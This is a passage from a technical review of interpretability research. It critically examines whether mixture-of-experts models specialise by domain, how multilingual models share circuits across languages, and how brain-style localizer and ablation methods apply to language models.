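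According to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), the Mixtral study compared how tokens from different domains were distributed among experts, while the DeepSeekMoE study used an ablation to measure the damage from excluding the most-used experts. Experts specialize cleanly on artificial data with well-separated clusters, but it is unclear whether they also do so on real text.

### The standing committee

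In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the same few experts dominate in every domain. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains such as mathematics, law and the humanities. For each domain, they averaged each expert's routing probability over the questions and kept the k experts with the highest averages in each layer. The table gives the average overlap between two domains' sets of experts.

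| Model | Routed experts per layer | Active per token | Average overlap | Overlap of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0.87 | about 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64, plus 2 shared | 6 | 0.87 | about 0.05 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.87 | about 0.03 |

For OLMoE, an overlap of 0.87 means two domains typically share seven or eight of their top eight experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues then define a "standing committee" in each layer. Candidates are experts that rank among the top k in more than 80% of the domains, and the committee consists of the candidates with the best combinations of high and stable rank. Committees have one to five members.

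In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts receive 70.5% of the routing weight. Only six routed experts run on each token, so if the same six ran every time with equal weights, any four of them would receive 66.7%. The 70.5% figure therefore adds little to the finding that the top experts are nearly the same in every domain.

The main weakness is that Wang, Xu and colleagues read the routing at the last token of each question. If every prompt ends with a cue such as "Answer:", that token is the same in every domain, and the model always produces the letter of an option there. A model could use separate experts for law and chemistry while it processes the questions, then use the same experts to produce the letter.

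Load balancing makes this explanation more plausible. If a few experts dominated on all tokens, the balancing term would penalize it. But the last token is perhaps one in a hundred, so the same few experts can handle nearly all last tokens with little effect on the overall balance. Strong concentration on the last token is therefore weak evidence of concentration on the rest of the prompt.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also ran a check on web text, using 1,000 passages in ten languages, grouped by language instead of subject. They did this only for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and gave no overlap figure. Small committees appeared again, with 12% to 66% of the routing weight, so the concentration is not limited to exam questions.

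However, the exam and web-text committees had mostly different members. In the 14 layers with published results, only eight of the 28 committee members on web text were also in the same layer's exam committee. Chance alone would produce about one match, so some experts seem to be important for both kinds of text.

Committee membership is also sensitive to the cutoff. When Wang, Xu and colleagues changed k from 8 to 6 for OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained, and at k = 12 fewer than 30% did.

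Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimated more directly how much prompt format matters in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They located the most important neurons inside the experts of six models, using all the tokens in each text. Multiple-choice and open-ended texts on the same subject shared 35% of these neurons on average. Two samples with the same subject and format shared 67% if they were multiple-choice and 61% if they were open-ended.

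A common exam format also made different subjects look more alike. In OLMoE, two subjects shared an average of 17.0% of their top 1% of neurons when questions were multiple-choice, and 8.9% when they were open-ended. In Qwen3, the figures were 12.7% and 7.2%. The open-ended set also included computer code, so format was not the only difference. Still, format probably accounts for a substantial part of the 0.87, especially because reading only the last token should strengthen its effect.

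### What masking the committee does

Wang, Xu and colleagues also masked the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time, so that the router divided its weight among the other experts.

| Masked layer | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

Masking these experts does great damage, but this doesn't show that they are unusually important without a comparison to masking randomly chosen experts or experts used equally often. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

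With layer 26 masked, only about 5% of the answers the model gave were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had only lost its knowledge or its ability to reason would do no worse than guessing. The masking probably disrupted the form of the answers, which again suggests that some committee members perform functions specific to the exam format.

Wang, Xu and colleagues describe the committee as handling logic and grammar, and other experts as handling domain knowledge. Their evidence is that the router sends words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" to the same committee members in several domains. But a router that responded only to word identity would do the same, even if those experts controlled no reasoning.

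### Experts for narrow operations

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialize in narrow operations rather than whole subjects. For each expert in selected layers of three models, they found the passages where it added most to the residual stream. They measured this contribution by multiplying the routing weight by the size of the expert's output, which avoids counting experts that run but do almost nothing. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of each expert from 20 such passages.

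One expert in a late layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX. Another, in an early layer, completes fragments of chemical names, such as the "amine" in "glutamine". A third handles patents and legal documents, and so comes close to being a domain expert. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

A second language model tested each description by using it to distinguish ten new passages where the expert was active from ten where it was not. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which is 1 when the model picks out exactly the right passages. They therefore predict fairly well when an expert will be highly active.

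These descriptions may still cover only a small part of what each expert does. When use is balanced, each OLMoE expert receives one eighth of all tokens, and closing LaTeX brackets cannot make up close to that much of ordinary text. Each Qwen3 expert receives one sixteenth, which is far more than text about Iranian counties could fill. The bracket and county experts must therefore be doing other things on most of their tokens. The descriptions would miss this more routine work because they come from the passages where each expert is most active.

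*RouterInterp* (2026) hypothesizes that each expert handles a collection of small, unrelated "micro-domains", much as a neuron in superposition responds to unrelated features. Load balancing may encourage such collections, since a single rare micro-domain would not give an expert its required share of tokens.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether experts make the model more likely to produce the words their descriptions predict. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the tested expert should run on "the" and promote "room". They wrote 20 sentences for each of 30 experts in OLMoE and ranked the experts in a layer by their contribution to the target word. In most cases, the tested expert ranked first or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router skipped the tested expert 80% of the time.

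Ranking first is good evidence for an expert's description, but ranking in the top eight is weak evidence. OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token and the rest contribute nothing, so almost any selected expert with a positive contribution ranks in the top eight. The test also calculates contributions without removing anything, so ablating the bracket expert and counting unclosed brackets would show more directly whether the model depends on it.

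Their final argument for narrow operations is that, in late layers, an expert's output is more distinctive when they sort the vocabulary into 5,000 small groups than into ten broad ones. But merging small groups into larger ones cannot increase this kind of score, so we should expect some advantage for the small groups, and only the size of the gap is informative.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing reflects the geometry of the model's hidden states, so tokens with similar states go to similar experts. Nothing in ordinary training makes that similarity match human ideas of a subject or an operation, which is a reason to be cautious about describing experts in those terms.

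### Domain preferences inside mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues think the disagreement comes partly from treating each expert as a single unit. They score a neuron's importance for a domain as

I = √(Σₜ (pₜaₜ)²) · ‖w‖

Here pₜ is the expert's routing weight on token t, aₜ is the neuron's activation, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector through which the neuron affects the expert's output. A neuron scores zero on tokens that aren't routed to its expert. For each domain, Zhou and colleagues kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

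Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%. The two ranges correspond to about 0.41 to 0.59 and 0.08 to 0.13 on the overlap index used for circuits.

The important neurons for a domain are concentrated in certain experts. Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons they had selected for exactly one domain. On average, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of a domain's exclusive neurons. The router sent these experts a larger share of that domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points. So experts specialize by domain to some degree, but they also process tokens from other domains.

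Two domains that use the same expert often use different neurons within it. If routing alone determined which neurons matter, every domain would rank an expert's neurons in the same order. In OLMoE, two domains could then share up to 40% of their top neurons, but they shared 24%. Even if law and chemistry both use expert 17 in the standing committee, they may depend on largely different parts of it.

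Some of the sharing between domains comes from the words they have in common. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every sample, and in OLMoE the proportion of neurons shared between domains rose from 24% to 48%. Samples from the same domain still shared 86%, so the same word can use different neurons depending on the text around it.

Routing can also stay stable while the experts change. The importance rankings of OLMoE's neurons in the first and last saved versions from pretraining had a correlation of only 0.34. Yet in many intervals when the rankings changed noticeably, at most 5% of tokens moved between experts, so little of this change would have been visible in a router log.

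These importance scores are correlational, but a pruning experiment gives some causal evidence. Zhou and colleagues removed half the neurons from Qwen3's experts. The model scored 4.0% on a programming test when they used all eleven of their text collections to choose which neurons to keep, but 66.8% with the same number of neurons when they used only the five open-ended collections. The model's programming ability evidently depends on neurons that the broader selection removed.

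### Training a model to keep a document's experts together

The evidence so far comes from models built mainly to run efficiently. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) instead trained a model so that small groups of experts would work without the rest. They assumed that tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so they restricted each document's tokens to one pool of experts and gave the model no subject labels.

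For a document with T tokens, the pool is

D = the d experts with the highest (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

where pₜ is the list of routing probabilities for token t. The router sets the probability of every expert outside D to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and then chooses k experts for each token as usual.

The earlier token had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose its document's averages are 0.35, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.20, and d = 3. The pool is experts 1, 3 and 4, so the token goes to experts 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, with weights of 0.50/0.70 = 0.71 and 0.15/0.70 = 0.21. During training, d varied at random between documents so that the model would work with pools of different sizes.

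Ordinary load balancing can work against this constraint. If a batch contains only a few documents, using the experts evenly within it means spreading each document over many experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore balanced use over much larger batches, where different documents can use different experts while overall use stays even. Without this change, training was unstable. The way developers calculate the balancing term can therefore make domain experts less likely to form during training.

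EMO has 14 billion weights and 128 experts per layer, and uses about one billion weights per token. EMO and a standard model with the same architecture each trained on a trillion tokens. With every expert available, EMO scored 42.8 on MMLU and the standard model scored 42.4, but EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the four other sets of tests. The constraint seems to lower scores slightly overall.

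The difference between EMO and the standard model was much larger when each kept only the experts most relevant to each subject. With 32 of the 128 experts, EMO lost about one point and the standard model about ten. With 16, they lost about three and fifteen. Guessing scores about 25 on MMLU, so a loss of fifteen points would leave the standard model barely better than guessing.

EMO's groups of experts therefore largely pass the reverse test for a specialist, which keeps only the parts that serve one task, but the standard model's groups do not. Randomly chosen groups did much worse in EMO as well, so its success does not come from all its experts being interchangeable. However, the attention heads and the shared expert stayed in place, and they may do a lot of the computation that all subjects need.

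Wang, Bhagia and Min also took the standard model after a trillion tokens of training and applied the document constraint only during a final 50 billion tokens. The table gives MMLU scores for this version and for EMO.

| Experts kept per layer | Constraint throughout | Constraint only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

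With 32 experts, the late constraint limited the loss to 3.5 points, compared with about ten for the standard model. So a fairly short period of training can make an existing model considerably more modular. This is evidence that neither the data nor the architecture fixes how a model divides its work.

The two training methods also grouped tokens differently. When Wang, Bhagia and Min clustered tokens by their routing, the standard model's clusters included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's included health, news reporting and US politics.

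They then compared average expert use across 24 kinds of web page. Most pairs of domains had a cosine similarity above 0.6 in the standard model, while EMO's similarities were generally below 0.4, especially in later layers. This confirms that domains in a standard model share many experts on web pages as well as on exams. It is not evidence for a small committee, because two domains can have a high cosine similarity even if their most-used experts differ. For example, if one domain uses four experts in proportions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another uses them in the reverse order, their top two experts are different but their cosine similarity is still 0.67.

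### Different experts, same computation

A router log records which experts ran. Zhou and colleagues' results show why two domains that use the same expert may still not share a computation. It can also be a mistake to infer that domains using different experts rely on different computations, because two experts can contain copies of the same procedure.

Load balancing makes such copies more likely. Suppose every token in OLMoE needs a certain operation. If each expert handles one eighth of the tokens, at least eight experts need a copy of the operation, unless the attention heads perform it. The router might then send legal text to some copies and chemistry text to others. The log would show two sets of specialists, although the model has one general procedure stored several times. Shared experts reduce the need for copies, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts and still has a standing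 committee, which suggests that shared experts do not necessarily absorb everything that domains have in common.

One could test whether experts are copies of one another by exchanging them. Suppose chemistry tokens are sent to the experts normally used for law. If accuracy hardly changes, the two sets probably do similar work. If accuracy falls sharply, and exchanging experts within chemistry does much less damage, the experts are more likely to be specialists. The same test would help show whether ScaleZero's experts are copies or specialists.

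## Testing what languages share in a multilingual model

Texts about law and chemistry differ in both subject and vocabulary, so when a model sends them to different experts, either difference could be the reason. A translation changes almost every word but keeps the meaning roughly the same. Researchers can therefore ask a model the same question in several languages, and different questions in the same language. Parts of the model that respond to meaning should behave alike when the same question is translated, and parts that respond to wording should behave alike when different questions share a language.

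The separation isn't perfect, because languages share names, digits and loanwords. The model also splits different languages into tokens differently, and this step, which comes before it processes meaning, can make it do worse in one language.

### One question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They traced how features, which are directions in the model's activity, activated one another to produce the answer. The circuits were similar in all three languages, as Willison (2025) notes. Many features near the input responded to words of one language. Many in the middle layers responded to an idea, such as smallness or being an opposite, in any language. Features near the output were often specific to a language and helped produce "big"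 or "grand".

If this picture is right, it should be possible to change the idea, the operation or the language separately. Replacing "small" with "hot" in the middle layers should change the answer to the French prompt from "grand" to "froid" ("cold"). According to ht0324, who reviewed the paper, all three kinds of swap worked, though some needed about four times the normal activation. The need for such strong interventions suggests that the features captured only part of the mechanism. Haiku also had more language-independent features than smaller models did.

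In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in models whose training data they controlled. They trained eight small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other four languages split the rest evenly. To find features, they trained a substitute for each model's MLP blocks that expresses their output as a sum of a few features.

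They then scored how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the languages:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the feature's active passages that are in a given language, and the sum runs over the five languages. A feature active only in French scores 0. One split evenly between French and English scores 0.69, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1.61.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end, whatever the share of English. The four-layer models didn't show this pattern. A high score alone doesn't show shared meaning, because a feature that responds to commas would also be active in every language. However, the circuits for particular sentences also had multilingual clusters in the middle layers. Circuits for predicting words like "the" stayed mostly specific to one language.

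Harrasse and colleagues also switched off one language's features in the late layers and added the features from a translated prompt. Words in the new language then ranked much higher among the model's predictions, although producing exactly the right word usually required further changes. So these late features partly control which language the model writes in.

### Verb agreement in 29 languages

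Grammar is a harder test than opposites because languages don't all require the same operations. Spanish changes the verb with the subject (*hablo*, "I speak", but *habla*, "he speaks"). Swedish uses *talar* for every subject, and English adds an ending only after "he", "she" or "it".

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared this operation across 29 languages and five model families. They asked for conjugations with a fixed prompt that ends in a pronoun. Then they used activation patching to test every attention head. They copied a head's output from a "he" prompt, for example, into a run on the matching "I" prompt, and measured

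recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_I) / (Δ_he − Δ_I)

where Δ is how strongly the model prefers *habla* to *hablo*. Suppose Δ is 3 on the "he" prompt and −2 on the "I" prompt, and copying one head's output raises it from −2 to −1. That head recovers 1/5, or 0.2, of the difference.

Each language gets a map with one score per head. Among languages that conjugate, the correlation between two languages' maps within the same model averaged 0.59. The average was lowest for changing "they" to "we" (0.50) and highest for changing "I" to "you" (0.69). The standard deviation across comparisons was 0.32, so some pairs of languages had very similar maps and others had little in common. In a model with saved versions from training, similarity tended to rise during training, which suggests that the sharing develops gradually.

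To include languages like Swedish, Gidi and colleagues used a looser measure, which was only the rise in the score of the correct verb form. Maps for two conjugating languages were again much more similar than maps for a conjugating and a non-conjugating language. When the subject was "he", which requires a verb ending in English, the English maps became more similar to those of the conjugating languages in all six models.

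In Swedish, the correct verb is the same for every subject, so patching has little to restore and the resulting map may be mostly noise. The low similarity for Swedish is therefore weak evidence that it has its own machinery. The English result is more useful because it shows that the model uses similar heads for English and other languages when the task is the same.

The shared heads also distributed their attention similarly across languages, with an average similarity of 0.93. But Gidi and colleagues divided attention into only three parts: the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. In conjugating languages, the important heads gave 29% of their attention to the pronoun and 69% to everything else, compared with 18% and 76% in non-conjugating ones. Even these two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so if the 0.93 is also a cosine, it is weak evidence that the heads perform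 the same function.

The maps ignore the sign of each score, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another counts as similar in both. They also leave out the MLP neurons, which matter for English agreement in the model that Arora and colleagues studied. Copying a head's output from a Spanish prompt into the model's run on an Italian prompt would test more directly whether the model can use the same signal in both languages.

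### Where a model keeps track of language

*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) cites several earlier studies that located language-specific processing mainly in the first and last layers. Tang and colleagues (2024) found neurons whose activity differed between languages. Related or similar languages shared many of these neurons, with an overlap of around 25% for Japanese and Chinese, and disabling one language's neurons could harm performance in the other. English had far fewer such neurons than other languages. Wendler and colleagues (2024) examined what word each layer would predict if the model stopped there. For non-English prompts, the middle layers often favoured the English word before later layers switched to the required language.

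Martins and Dunn tested whether the middle layers stop representing which language a sentence is in. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. They averaged the activity over each sentence's tokens, then averaged the results for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to their own language's average.

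Martins and Dunn also trained a simple classifier to recognise 200 languages from each layer's activity. Its F1 score was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88. They conclude that information about language is present throughout the model.

This refutes the idea that the middle layers discard the language, but it is compatible with those layers also representing shared meaning. Suppose a layer represents a sentence with one number for its language, 10 for Spanish and −10 for French, and a second number between −1 and 1 for its meaning. Sentences will cluster by language, and a classifier can identify the language without error. A sentence and its translation still have the same second number, so any later step that uses only that number treats them identically. Martins and Dunn acknowledge that their results don't rule out such shared information. One way to look for it is to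 subtract each language's average position and then check whether translations are nearest neighbours.

Traces of the original words also remain in the residual stream unless a later layer removes them. A classifier can detect these traces even if no middle layer uses them, as with the directions that Saha and colleagues removed with little effect. Martins and Dunn did not intervene inside the model, so their experiments show where a classifier can identify the language, but not where that information affects the model's output.

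They also report that the model treats sentences valid in both Spanish and Portuguese as closer to Spanish. The distances they measured give mixed support for this. In layer 8, 77% of these sentences were nearest to the Portuguese average. In the last layer, 68% were nearest to the French average, as were 97% of the sentences with a clearly Portuguese context. The averages came from parliamentary debates and the test sentences from news, so the difference in style may have distorted the comparison.

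### Experts that prefer Hebrew or English

In a mixture-of-experts model, the routing offers another way to compare languages. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, ran about 1,300 matching passages in Hebrew and English through two models with 128 routed experts per layer. For each expert, they compared the average routing probabilities h on Hebrew and e on English:

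preference = (h − e) / (h + e)

They counted an expert as preferring a language if the result was above 0.1 or below -0.1. This threshold is low, since a 55 to 45 ratio of probabilities reaches it. They then trained both models further on a mixture of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English.

| Model | Prefer Hebrew | Prefer English | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| The same, after more training | 22 | 19 | 87 |
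| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| The same, after more training | 0 | 1 | 127 |

The counts are seriously flawed because Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged each expert's preference over all the layers, even though expert 5 in one layer is a different network from expert 5 in the next. If their preferences for Hebrew are +0.8 and −0.8, the average is zero and "expert 5" counts as shared. The table therefore probably understates how many experts have a language preference.

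Comparisons within each layer avoid this problem and support the same conclusion. The average cosine similarity between expert use in Hebrew and English was 0.72 in Qwen3 and 0.82 in Nemotron, and further training raised Nemotron's to 0.96. Similarity was lowest in the deepest layers of every version, which fits the finding that features in late layers control the output language. In those layers, the original models also concentrated Hebrew tokens on fewer experts than they did English tokens. The original Qwen3 did the same with Japanese, so the cause may be scarce training data more than anything particular to Hebrew.

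So a preference for one language can shrink considerably when the training data become more balanced. But more sharing did not reliably come with better performance. Nemotron's average on six Hebrew tests rose from 65.6 to 68.0, while Qwen3's rose by less than a point and its score on one reasoning test fell by seven points. The extra Hebrew text could explain the gains even if the routing contributed nothing.

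### Removing shared and language-specific weights

Evidence from routing and readable information is correlational, so ablation is a useful complement. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights from six models with about 7 to 14 billion weights each. They first fine-tuned a copy of each model on novels in English, Chinese or French. They calculated each weight's importance for a language by multiplying its size by the total size of its gradients during this training.

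The shared "core" was the 1% of weights with the highest importance summed over the three languages. To find the language-specific sets, Cui and colleagues ranked the weights by importance within each language and chose those that ranked much higher in one language than in the others. A weight at the 95th percentile for French, the 60th for English and the 55th for Chinese gets a French-specific score of 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. They then zeroed one set of weights at a time.

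Cui and colleagues relied mainly on an indirect measure, which was how well each model's final layer could predict the brain activity of 112 people scanned while listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the core lowered the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60.3%. Removing language-specific weights lowered it much less, and mostly for speakers of the matching language. Removing English or French weights also affected predictions for the other language's speakers more than predictions for Chinese speakers.

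The language-specific lesions are more informative because they removed similar numbers of weights, so general damage would not explain why the effect depended on which language's weights were removed. But the French novels also differed from the English ones in style and subject, so some "French" weights may be specific to those books.

The core lesion practically destroyed the model's ability to predict text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on English text, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that guesses uniformly has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, and 3.8 million is many times that. Almost any measure of language processing should collapse in such a model. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare removing the core with removing randomly chosen weights. A stricter control would remove weights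 of similar size to those in the core, because the importance score favours large weights and zeroing those may be unusually harmful.

The definition of the core doesn't guarantee that the languages share its weights either, because a weight with importances of 9, 0 and 0 across the three languages has a higher sum than one with 2, 2 and 2. Selecting weights by their lowest importance across the languages would avoid this. Testing every lesioned model on the same questions in all three languages would also measure what the models share without relying on brain data.

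### When languages compete for capacity

A network of fixed size often gets worse at individual languages as more are added, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. This happens even though sharing should reduce the capacity that each extra language needs.

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tests models that rewrite informal spellings in standard form. On average, performance was best with two or three languages and about 40% lower with twelve. The total training data grew with the number of languages in that experiment, and when the total was capped, performance fell by 52%. Adding data therefore didn't remove the problem, but the experiment can't separate a lack of capacity from interference or from less training in each language.

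*ATLAS* (2025) proposes a scaling law that distinguishes two of these costs, using mixtures of 4 to 50 languages. For a model with N weights, K languages and D training tokens in the language of interest, the loss contains the terms

A · K^φ / N^α and B · K^ψ / D^β

The first is the loss from limited capacity, and the second is the loss from limited data. If ψ is negative, each language needs less data of its own when the model learns more languages, which is positive transfer, while a positive ψ means that the languages interfere.

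The ratio φ/α can be read as a rough measure of sharing, with lower values meaning more sharing. If the model were a library of separate specialists, each language would have N/K weights and the first term would become A · K^α / N^α, so φ would equal α. If the model used one general procedure, extra languages would need no extra capacity, and φ would be zero. To keep the first term constant when the number of languages doubles, the model must grow by a factor of 2^(φ/α). With invented values of φ = 0.1 and α = 0.3, this factor is 1.26, compared with 2 for the library and 1 for the general procedure. The ratio only summarizes the loss, so it can't be used to identify which parts the languages share.

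In principle, adding languages can require very little extra capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a representation space need grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep its quality under two formal conditions. If capacity is exactly proportional to the logarithm, going from 10 to 100 languages doubles the capacity needed, whereas separate spaces would need ten times as much. The proof concerns how a model can arrange its representations. A model also has to learn each language's words and grammar, and training may not find the best arrangement. The paper does find a curse of multilinguality in practice, the size of which depends on data, computation and the method of evaluation.

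### Shared meaning or translation into English

If the middle layers favour English words, the model may translate every question into English, solve it there and translate the answer back. Schut and colleagues (2025) and Zhao and colleagues (2024) interpret their results roughly this way. Zhao and colleagues found that a version of Llama adapted to Chinese relied mainly on Chinese, so the dominant training language seems to matter. Alternatively, the model may use a shared space of concepts that lies closer to English because English supplied most of the training data.

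Reading out the words that a middle layer would predict can't settle whether the layer represents concepts in English or in a form that belongs to no language. The method can only return words, and a concept that belongs to no language will still be nearest to some word. If the model was trained mostly on English, that word will often be English.

Harrasse and colleagues offer some evidence for the neutral account. Their models used shared middle layers across languages even when the training data was split equally among all five, and they found no systematic alignment with English features. Sharing therefore doesn't require a dominant language. But a model trained on 90% English might still translate into English internally, and they never made another language dominant. Training matched models on 90% Arabic or 90% Chinese would show whether the shared space shifts toward whichever language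 is in the majority.

Swapping "small" for "hot" should work whether the middle layers contain a neutral concept or an English word, so it doesn't distinguish the accounts either. A better test is to remove what is specific to English from the middle layers while the model answers French questions in French. If the model translates through English, this should harm the French answers about as much as English ones, and removing what is specific to German should harm them much less. If the middle layers are neutral, removing English should leave most French answers intact. An intermediate result would suggest that some tasks or words go through English.

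It is hard to decide which parts of a model are specific to English. Tang and colleagues found few neurons specific to English, as one would expect if the parts that process English are largely the parts that all languages share. Ablating those shared parts would harm every language and wrongly appear to confirm that the model translates through English. Cui and colleagues' English lesion comes closest to the right experiment. It affected predictions of brain activity for French speakers more than for Chinese speakers, which suggests overlap between related languages more than translation through English for all languages. But the lesion covered every layer, and predicting brain activity is only an indirect measure of whether a model can still answer a question.

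Another test uses meanings that English covers with a single word. German has *kennen* for knowing a person and *wissen* for knowing a fact, and Spanish has *conocer* and *saber*, while English uses "know" for both. If a model translated single German words into Spanish using only the English word as an intermediate step, it would often confuse the two. Correct translations would rule out that process, but the model might still use English and recover the distinction from the original German word, which its attention heads can still access. Blocking attention to the German word after the middle layers would show whether the shared space itself preserves the distinction.

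## Comparing networks with the human brain

Some people who lose much of their language to brain damage can still do arithmetic and work out what others believe. People therefore don't seem to need to put every problem into words, though language models may work differently. Neuroscientists have long studied which human abilities have their own brain regions, and several groups now apply their methods to artificial networks.

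### Specialised regions and one that many tasks use

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. It divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain many neurons. Researchers find specialised regions with a localizer, which compares activity in two conditions that differ mainly in how much they use the ability being studied.

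Kanwisher and colleagues (1997) identified a region that responds selectively to faces. Fedorenko and colleagues (2010) compared brain responses to sentences and to lists of non-words, and located a language network, mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) studied a region near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes that is active when people reason about other minds. This region is part of the theory-of-mind network.

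*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) summarises evidence that damage confined to the brain's language areas severely impairs language but leaves arithmetic, general reasoning and theory of mind largely intact. This is half of a double dissociation. The other half would be damage elsewhere that impairs reasoning and spares language.

The multiple-demand network (Duncan, 2010) covers frontal, parietal and temporal areas in both hemispheres. It becomes more active as a task gets harder, whether the task is spatial, verbal or mathematical. Ivanova and colleagues (2020) found that people rely mainly on these general-purpose regions to understand computer code, even though code is a kind of text.

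A brain region that is active during many hard tasks could be running one general procedure. It could also be a reused component that supplies working memory and attention, which each task combines with its own task-specific processing. Greater activity on harder problems fits both possibilities, because a hard problem may need more steps and more items held in memory.

Brain imaging alone can't easily show whether two tasks use the same neurons, since a voxel is more like a whole MLP block than a single neuron. Two tasks can activate the same voxel through different neurons, just as two tasks in a language model can use different neurons in the same block.

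The multiple-demand network seems better described as reusable control than as a complete procedure for all reasoning, because reasoning about people and about physical objects draws on other networks. Whether all formal reasoning uses one procedure is a more open question. A patient who lost arithmetic but kept logic would be evidence that arithmetic needs something logic doesn't, since damage to a shared procedure should impair both.

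### Faces, objects and sentences

Artificial networks can develop divisions similar to the brain's. Dobs and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained convolutional networks to recognise both faces and objects. The networks developed a specialised subnetwork for each task, although nobody had built that division into the architecture. Specialised face processing therefore doesn't require a brain's evolutionary history. But a study of two visual tasks can't show how a network would divide up dozens of tasks, or whether it would have a general system alongside the specialised ones.

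AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted the localizer, a test neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network, to language models. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and recorded every number in the residual stream after each layer. They treated each number as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. The "language units" were the 1% whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences than for non-words.

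They then ablated these language units in ten models. The damaged models produced gibberish when given "The quick brown fox", but still continued with "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were ablated instead. Ablating just 0.125% of the units, or about 164 in the example, noticeably reduced scores on three sets of language tests. The language units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code.

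The same approach worked much less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used localizers for the multiple-demand and theory-of-mind networks. Ablating the selected units reduced performance more than ablating random units in only three of the ten models on difficult mathematics, and in four on questions about false beliefs. Most of the models may have lacked specialized units for these abilities, or the localizers may have failed to find them.

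The language result is only half of a double dissociation. Petersen (2025) quotes Martin Schrimpf, one of the researchers, as saying that the team did not test whether other abilities survive the loss of the language units. That test would be harder to interpret than in people, because a language model receives every problem as text. If it can't process the question, it will fail at arithmetic even if the units it uses for arithmetic are intact.

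In later work, AlKhamissi and colleagues built the division into a mixture-of-experts model by training experts that correspond to brain networks. According to Han and colleagues, this preserved reasoning performance and made the model easier to interpret and steer. The result is evidence that brain-like modules need not reduce reasoning performance, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

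### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han and colleagues searched six models, each with between 24 and 123 billion weights, for modules that nobody had built in. Their tasks covered four domains, each associated with a different brain network. The language tasks include choosing between "stand" and "stands", and the formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and code. The physical tasks include judging whether an iron chain floats, and the social tasks include judging how someone feels after losing a competition.

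For each task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching to select the 0.1% of MLP neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model) that most supported the correct answer. They compared these sets between tasks, then intervened on one task's neurons and tested the model on another task. The table gives the overlap index and the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over pairs of different tasks.

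| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
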